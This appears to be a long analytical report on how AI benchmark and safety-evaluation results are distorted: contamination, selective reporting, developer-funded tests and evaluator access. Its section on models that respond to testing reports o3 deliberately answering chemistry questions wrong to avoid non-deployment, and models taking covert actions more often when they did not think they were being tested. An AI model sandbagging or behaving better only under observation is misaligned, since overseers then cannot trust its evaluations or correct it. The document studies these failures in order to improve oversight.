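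If a state appears to have gained 0.10 more than the average state, its true lead is probably nearer 0.05. State tests cover almost every pupil and have much less of this noise. According to reardon and colleagues, a state's own trend, once corrected, sometimes estimates the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP result does. So an inflated measure can still be useful if someone knows how inflated it is, and finding that out requires a low-stakes measure.

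### Low effort when nothing depends on the result

Lowering the stakes creates the opposite problem, because pupils may not try. Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2019. High-school pupils in the United States and Shanghai sat 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers gave some of the American pupils $25 and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they did not answer correctly. Pupils in Shanghai got a similar offer in their own currency.

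The Americans who stood to lose money scored higher than those who did not, but the money made no clear difference in Shanghai. Nobody had time to learn mathematics between hearing about the money and starting the test, so the American gain must have come from effort. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 PISA mathematics rankings.

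Low effort distorts trends in scores less than it distorts the scores themselves. If it lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations in both 2020 and 2024 (an invented figure), the change between them is still correct. Klein and colleagues use this argument to defend their NAEP comparison. The argument fails if pupils try less hard over time, and it doesn't apply to rankings of countries whose pupils differ in effort.

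With AI, much of the effort has to come from the tester, who chooses the prompts and tools and decides how long the model may work on each task. A tester who runs every model on its default settings will understate what the models can do. As with pupils, this is acceptable when measuring a trend, but only while the defaults stay the same.

### Which way a developer wants the score to move

A school always wants a higher score, but an AI developer may want a high score on a coding benchmark, which helps sell the model, and a low score on a test of whether the model can help someone attack a computer network. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that existing proposals for governing frontier AI often tie pauses or extra safeguards to the results of such dangerous-capability tests. A developer who put less work into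 drawing out the model's best performance would get the low score without obviously cheating.

Testers should expect results to overstate a model's capability when high scores help sell it, and to understate it when high scores would trigger rules. Fresh tasks help expose overstatement, because a model trained on an old benchmark does worse on new questions. They do little to expose understatement, which requires a tester who tries hard to make the model succeed.

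Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think the problem is worse in AI than in schools. In what they call the measurement trap, the tests used to oversee AI belong to the same competitive industry as the models, and developers optimize for them. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, and a model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

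A model's weights normally stay fixed while someone tests it, and an evaluation affects later versions only if the developer trains on the results or uses them to choose between versions. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, with no human in between. One way to prevent the results from influencing later versions is to keep the tasks and individual results from the people who train the model.

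They advise overseers to check whether their tests still work by looking for scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains with no matching improvement in use. Overseers should also employ several evaluators with different incentives, report several measures instead of one combined score, and let each evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Introducing a new test breaks the series for anyone tracking a trend, but the surveyor can reduce the damage by running the old and new tests side by side for a while.

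### Ways to lower the stakes

The most direct way to limit the consequences for developers is to report only group results. A survey could publish the average rate of unsafe answers for all chatbots on sale without naming them. No developer would lose sales because of the survey, but customers could not use it to choose a product, and the average could look reassuring even if one model were very dangerous.

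Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small group. Suppose the survey reports that three developers have an average unsafe-answer rate of 6%. A developer that knows its own rate is 2% can work out that the other two average (3 × 6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 8%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's rate. The survey therefore needs a minimum group size, but few companies build frontier models. NAEP compromises by naming states but not schools.

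Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by preparing for them, though it could still gain as much from a high score. The TAAS questions were public after each round, while NCES can hold back questions that it plans to reuse. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions or the answer key, so some independent reviewers need to see both in confidence. Secrecy is also harder to maintain with AI than with schoolchildren, because a closed model usually runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer receives every question that a tester sends. The surveyor should ask the developer to agree not to keep or study the questions, and should hold some back for later rounds in case it does.

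Delayed publication keeps the result out of the launch period, when a score can help sales most. But the result may then describe a model that customers no longer use. Ho and Polikoff report that education researchers consider NAEP hard to act on because its results are late and highly aggregated. AI changes faster than schools do, and Truong and colleagues point out that when a system keeps changing, a single estimate of its ability is out of date by the time anyone reports it. Delay would also be indefensible if a test uncovered an immediate danger, so the surveyor should agree in advance on which findings to report to the developer and the authorities immediately.

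Klein and colleagues suggest that a state use one set of tests for decisions about individual pupils and another, given by outsiders to a sample, for judging schools and programmes. For AI, a regulator would use one set of tasks to decide whether a model can be released, and the surveyor would use another to track the market. The separation lasts only as long as the regulator does not use the survey's tasks in a release decision.

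### Models that respond to being tested

AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model may then behave better than it does in ordinary use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which makes a model look less capable than it is. A model can recognize a test and still behave as usual, so a surveyor has to measure the recognition and the change in behaviour separately.

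Researchers can measure whether models recognize tests by asking them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Because the question mentions tests, the result shows that a model can tell the difference but is weaker evidence of how often it does so unasked. Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering, but this misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

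In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a rule. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took covert actions less often if it thought it was being tested and more often if it did not. So some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, and the rates in real use may have fallen by less.

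The same research found a clear case of sandbagging. During a chemistry test, o3 found a document saying that a model that scored too high would not be deployed, and it deliberately answered some questions wrong. Both models are now old, but *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in summer 2026, treats it as established that frontier models can recognize an evaluation and even detect its purpose.

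To measure sandbagging, a tester can give the same questions with and without a stated consequence. As an invented example, a model answers 82% of 200 questions correctly under a neutral prompt, and 61% when the prompt mentions that a high score will lead to restrictions. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{200}} \approx 0.044$$

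or 4.4 percentage points. A drop of 21 points is nearly five times that, far too large to be chance. The comparison would miss a model that underperformed under both prompts. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to keep any mention of thresholds, release decisions or restrictions out of the test material unless the tester is studying their effect.

Recognition can distort a trend even when behaviour in real use never changes. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognizes. The rate of bad behaviour in the survey is then

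$$r_{\text{survey}} = a \, r_{\text{recognized}} + (1-a) \, r_{\text{unrecognized}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognizes as tests and 5% of the cases it does not (these figures are again invented). If it recognizes 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.2%. If next year's model behaves identically but recognizes 60% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 2.6%. The surveyor would report that misbehaviour had dropped by more than a third, although the rate would still be 5% for users who never look like testers.

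More realistic tests reduce *a*. The tester can start from real tasks, supply files and tools that work, and remove giveaways such as an obviously fictional company or a temptation placed too conveniently in the first email. This brings the survey's figure closer to the rate in use, but realism cannot prove that the model failed to recognize the test. The tester should report the estimated recognition rate next to the result and repeat some of the same cases each year. A fall in misbehaviour is more convincing if recognition has not risen too.

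### Whether measurement alone changes anything

A survey without consequences may have no effect. Ho and Polikoff call publishing results without fixed rewards or penalties "public accountability". Its supporters hope that publicity will signal worthy goals, encourage competition and help weak performers learn from strong ones. About 20 American states had school report cards of this kind by 2002, but early research found they did not have the same positive effects as systems with consequences. California later built a public dashboard for its schools, but few people seem to look at it.

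Not all the evidence favours consequences. Many states and districts have made pupils with low test scores repeat a year. Ho and Polikoff find that this often raises scores for a while, but its long-term effects are close to zero and sometimes harmful. Publicity may also have more effect than the early research suggests. After NCES began placing state pass marks on the NAEP scale, the marks rose and moved closer together. Some states may have raised their standards because the comparison embarrassed them, although federal policy changed over the same years and could explain the rise.

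A survey can also lead to action without penalizing the individual systems it tests. If it shows that privacy failures have doubled across the market, a legislature can tighten the rules for every developer, including those outside the sample. No single developer can escape those rules by improving its own result, so it has little reason to game the survey. The survey has this effect only if the legislature acts on the results.

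### Random audits with consequences

Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose a design, the comprehension audit, that samples at random and does attach consequences. They are concerned that AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the staff responsible may no longer understand it. An independent auditor selects a piece of research work, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it. Without help from AI, they must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. At least one person in the group must be able to answer on each important point. Nobody has to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can do that fully.

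After a failure, the company must immediately pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. A failure must not count against individual employees in their performance reviews, so that they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

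Auditing everything would be impractical, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, the chance that 17 random audits all pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. An auditor who does 17 audits each quarter is therefore almost certain to notice a widespread loss of understanding. If only 5% of the work would fail, the same 17 audits would have only a 58% chance of finding a failure, so the proposal also lets auditors pick work that looks risky. They have to report those results separately, because deliberately chosen cases can't be used to estimate a trend.

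The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the auditor recognizes every one. If auditors hypothetically noticed only half the failures, a true rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits would fall from 99% to about 90%. A single failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. In this design, it is meant to prompt a closer look.

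Comprehension audits have some protection against Goodhart's law because employees cannot easily rehearse for one narrow test. Auditors prepare without telling the team, give short notice, and ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. The surest way for employees to prepare is to understand all of their work as they do it, which is what the audit is meant to encourage. Pupils who drilled for TAAS gained much less from their preparation.

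Some evidence of the problem the audits are meant to address comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined code submitted to public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on code with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and code review inside the leading companies may differ from review in public projects. No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade or how much work the audits would disrupt.

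The consequences would put pressure on the auditors too. A company facing a delayed launch has reason to want a lenient grade, and an auditor who depends on the company for income or access would be under more pressure to give one. Bodkin and colleagues would counter this with an oversight board, rules on conflicts of interest and, ideally, a legal requirement that takes the choice of auditor away from the company. They also want records of the meetings kept, so a second team could regrade a random sample of those records, with no consequences for the company. If the original auditors' pass rate rose over the years while the second team's stayed flat, the original grades would have inflated as the scores in Texas did.

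## How developers' part in testing changes the results

A developer has a reason to influence its model's score because the stakes are high. It also has plenty of opportunity, because the company that builds a model usually picks the benchmarks, runs them and publishes the results.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a random sample of 40 technical reports, the papers in which developers describe new models, from 64 reports on open-weight models. Only 8 of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party. If we treat this as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all 64 reports with such an evaluation is about 12% to 28%. Twenty-two of the 40 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only 8 reran the competing models under a single set-up.

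The 64 reports came from links in the documentation of a Hugging Face software library. Nearly half of the library's language-model designs have no link to a paper, so the sample misses the least documented models. Two language models read the reports, and a third resolved the cases where their answers differed. A script checked that the models' quotations appear in the reports, but no human has yet checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly.

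The score a developer gives its own model may be correct, but the developer's part in the testing can shift the result in several ways, some of which require no dishonesty.

### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, is the best-documented case. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem description and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. It passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests.

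The projects are public, so the problems and their solutions can easily end up in a model's training data. Testers call this contamination. It inflates the model's score and can happen by accident.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which software version had introduced it.

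OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to draw them out of the other model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Gemini did so for one task after receiving only the task's identification number.

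This shows that all three models had seen some of the test. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but did not publish an estimate of how many points they gained from this.

An outsider can look for inflation by comparing a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on fresh questions. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, write new questions every six months from recent research papers. Some of them ask the model to put shuffled sentences back in order. After one round of testing, the researchers publish the questions and stop using them. For one public test and one private test in the same field, their measure of overestimation is

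$$RS = \frac{2\,(\text{public score} - \text{private score})}{\text{public score} + \text{private score}}$$

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. If a model gets 80% on the public test and 60% on the private one (invented figures), the result is 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29.

The private test may be harder than the public one, or it may measure a different skill, such as ordering sentences from a mathematics paper instead of solving a mathematics problem. The tester therefore needs a comparison group, such as models that finished training before the public test appeared. If those models also have a gap of 0.29, contamination is probably not the cause.

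### Choosing the tasks, trials and tools

Even without contamination, two scores on SWE-bench Verified may measure different things. Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 as the best model on the benchmark. According to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*, the score covered only the 489 tasks that were compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure. The company later ran all 500, while OpenAI used a subset of 477. The other conditions also changed from one release to the next:

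| Model | Tasks | Reported set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Tools for running commands, editing files and planning (Data Phoenix mentions only the first two) |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
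| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Tools for running commands, handling files and submitting; average of 10 trials |

Leaving out a few tasks can matter when models' scores are close. A hypothetical OpenAI model that solves 382 of the 477 tasks would score 80.1%. On all 500 tasks, it would score 76.4% if it failed the other 23 and 81.0% if it solved them, a range of 4.6 points. By comparison, the best published score rose by only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

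Averaging more runs makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it in the long run. If a model solves each of 125 tasks in a 500-task benchmark about half the time and always gets the same result on the rest, its score will typically vary by about 1.1 points from run to run. An average of 5 runs varies by about 0.5 points and an average of 25 by about 0.2. A developer who published the best of 5 runs instead would gain about 1.3 points on average.

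Some ways of combining trials also change what is being measured. On AIME, a benchmark from a mathematics competition, OpenAI at one time gave the model credit if its most common answer was right, using 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3. A model that is right 40% of the time on each problem, and spreads its errors over many different wrong answers, would score 40% on single attempts, but its most common answer in 64 attempts would nearly always be right.

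Readers may miss all this even when a developer discloses it. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document that reports a model's test results at release), Anthropic listed several models' SWE-bench Verified scores together, although only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same set-up. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* warns that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those published at launch.

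One remedy is for an outsider to run every model the same way. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, describes doing this on a newer coding benchmark in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its results are easier to compare, but any faults in the benchmark still affect them.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Testing every model with the same set-up isn't always right. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, which control which earlier information the model still has available during a long task.

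Both scores are defensible. The 62.7% is the one to compare with other models' scores on the standard harness, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with software its developer designed for it. That score would matter more to a customer who will use the software, or to a government trying to find out the most the system can do.

Using one score in place of the other would be a mistake. If an analyst compared Astra's 99.9% with a competitor's score on the standard harness, the difference would include the effect of OpenAI's software. If a government took 62.7% as the limit of Astra's ability, it would underestimate it by about 37 points. A standard harness may also suit some models better than others. Publishing both scores, as the foundation did, avoids having to choose one for every reader.

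### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers usually finish training with several versions of a model and have to choose one. If they choose the version with the highest benchmark score and publish that score, it will tend to be too high, because it probably reflects luck as well as ability.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which on the site's scale gives the chance that model A beats model B as

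$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

where *s* is a model's score. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test variants privately, release one of them and leave the other scores unpublished.

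To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. The 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

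How much a developer gains from luck depends on the noise in each score and the number of attempts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the expected inflation as

$$\text{inflation} = \sigma \times E[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *K* is the number of variants and each *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The second factor is about 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. It grows slowly, so the first few extra attempts help most.

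The paper projects 10 points of inflation from human voting with 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch. That implies a σ of about 5 points if the developer tests 27 variants. Arena itself estimates about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The paper projects 41 points if a single AI judge with a single prompt replaces the voters, because collecting more battles does not remove that judge's quirks.

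Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena fairly objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and 10 points is a better estimate of the part of the gain due to luck. But real variants also differ in quality, and a developer with 27 of them can find the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The chosen variant may be better, at least at pleasing Arena's users, but a developer who submits only one model can't make that choice.

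Both the researchers and Arena have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine variants, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

Arena also announced a partial remedy. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has collected another 2,000 votes. Luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones, so a score based only on the new votes would be free of this bias.

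Private testing also gives the developer the prompts that users enter. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They then trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. When the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the live site could differ. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can raise a score considerably by training on questions similar to those in the test, even without seeing the test itself.

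### When nobody knows how many variants there were

A surveyor usually sees one published score and does not know how many others the developer discarded. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts it would take for a lead to stop being statistically convincing.

The correction needed for testing several variants depends on how similar they are. Two nearly identical models make the same mistakes on the same questions, so testing both gives the developer little extra chance of a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. At the usual one-sided 5% level, a single attempt needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors to be statistically significant. The best of five independent attempts needs about 2.3, and the best of 19 needs about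 2.8.

It is easy to overestimate how similar the results of different versions of a model are. Yang and Chen trained several versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 with all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 on a leaderboard that gives the two benchmarks equal weight. Equal weighting makes the leaderboard scores much more exposed to chance on GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, where the versions differed more.

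They also checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. Hidden variants could change the verdict only in the other three.

The top score on any leaderboard is likely to be somewhat inflated, even when each developer submits only one model, because the model in first place is more likely than most to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this inflation exceeds one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

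### Paying for the test

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on it, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see every problem and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many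 of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post, complained that most of them had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

None of this shows that the o3 score was wrong. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A company can also benefit from a test by using it to choose between versions of a model, but OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

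A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 250 problems whose answers its developer has seen (24%) and 5 of the 50 in the holdout (10%). The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{250} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{50}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points is good evidence of a problem. If the model instead solved 9 of the 50 (18%), the gap would be 6 points with a standard error of about 6, which chance could easily explain. These results are invented, and the comparison assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. Epoch could make sure of that by choosing the holdout at random from the full set.

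The arrangement also had benefits. Epoch had approached several possible funders for the benchmark, which was expensive to build, and OpenAI provided money and technical advice. The worst problems came from the secrecy and from OpenAI's access to the answers, and a developer could pay for a test without secrecy or access to the answers.

### Leaving results out

The scores of private variants on Chatbot Arena are also an example of missing results. LMArena's (2025) stated policy is to list only generally available models. The scores of Meta's 27 variants would have given the public a good idea of how much Meta's scores varied, but the leaderboard left out the variants that Meta did not release.

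Arena defended the policy by saying that it publishes the score of the model the developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score from testing. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, answered that this didn't address the main problem, which is that developers can still choose which model to release by its score, and the public loses useful information about the rest. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at once, such as three.

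The same thing can happen with whole benchmarks. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 12 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each has a standard error of 2 points. The developer's model will come out ahead on about 6 of the 12 by chance. If the developer publishes only those, readers will see its model lead on every benchmark in the report, by an average of about 1.6 points, even though each published score is accurate.

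A developer may also have a good reason to drop a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding that it was contaminated and faulty, and published its reasons. When a developer drops a benchmark without explanation, readers cannot judge whether the decision was justified.

### What developers can do better than outsiders

Excluding developers from testing would make some results less accurate, because they know which tools and prompts their models work best with. Astra's two scores suggest that an outsider without OpenAI's context-management software might have concluded that the model failed more than a third of a benchmark it could nearly complete. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a mistake of that size could lead a government to prepare for the wrong threat. A developer may not want a high score on such a test, and the model may deliberately underperform, but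 an evaluator can still ask the developer for the best tools and instructions and then run the test independently.

Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without safeguards. Suppose a model can write working attack code for 60% of test tasks, but a filter blocks 95% of the requests. An outsider testing the public version would record a success rate of 3%, which reflects the filter much more than the model's capability.

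A developer also has the advantage of knowing its own training data. It can search the data for a benchmark's questions, while outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's answers. It can also read the model's full reasoning, which outside users of closed models often cannot see. OpenAI found the "edit_only" example by reading that reasoning.

Finally, large developers can afford to check the tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers examine each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

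These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the best published score of 80.9% was already close to the highest a model could reach without guessing or remembering hidden requirements.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. A developer that removed faulty tasks found this way would probably raise its own score more than its competitors' scores. OpenAI avoided that problem by giving up the benchmark.

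OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first checked all the public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. In this process, 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the public set) broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

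This audit also looked for lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose that label more often than any other, and the AI-assisted review chose it for 4.1%. A model that passed all of those tasks but failed every other broken one could score at most about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the AI-assisted review's. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought a correct solution could fail. They may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them from training or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

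Outsiders can also audit benchmarks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an outside audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI had the advantage of enough money for hundreds of expert reviews and enough influence to get other companies' attention. Its findings are also easier to trust because it published examples from the Verified audit that others can check.

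The table sets out the usual effect of each kind of influence and what a surveyor can do about it.

| Route | Direction of bias | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test material | Up | The model recalls answers word for word, or does much worse on fresh tasks of equal difficulty | Use fresh or secret tasks; ask the developer to search its training data |
| Choosing tasks, trials, tools or effort | Up where a high score helps sales; often down on tests of dangerous capabilities | The set-up changes between releases, or the score covers only part of the benchmark | Run all models under one set-up; report the developer's preferred set-up separately |
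| Testing many variants and publishing the best | Up | The score falls when the chosen model faces new tasks or voters | Retest the chosen model on fresh data; disclose the number of variants |
| Funding or owning the test | Up if the developer can see the tasks or answers; otherwise uncertain | The model does worse on held-out tasks than on those the developer has seen | Disclose funding and access from the start; keep a large random holdout |
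| Leaving results out | Up where a high score helps sales; down where it would raise concern | Benchmarks or variants disappear without explanation | List all planned tests in advance and publish every result |

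## Giving outside evaluators access and independence

Most of the remedies in that table need someone outside the company who can see enough to check its claims and can publish the results even if the company dislikes them. Developers decide how much outsiders may see, and they usually want more say over what outsiders publish in return for deeper access.

### What each level of access allows

At the lowest level of access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. Researchers call this black-box access. It is enough to measure how often a commercial chatbot gives out a customer's address, because the public also sees only its answers.

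Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model refuses a dangerous request, these probabilities can show whether it came close to complying. Without them, an evaluator would have to send the same request many times to find out.

Deeper access includes activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. An evaluator can train a small neural network, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them, such as one that tends to appear when the model writes something false. An evaluator who also has training data and checkpoints can study how the model came to behave as it does. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that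 could only send prompts did not.

Evaluators can learn things from staff and internal records that they can't learn by prompting a model, such as whether a company ignored a warning before a release. Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

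An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still lack control over the report. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received far more than a customer could: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before it was published.

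Britain's AISI had too little access to properly test the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that the final version blocked all the serious attacks its testers had verified, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's claims.

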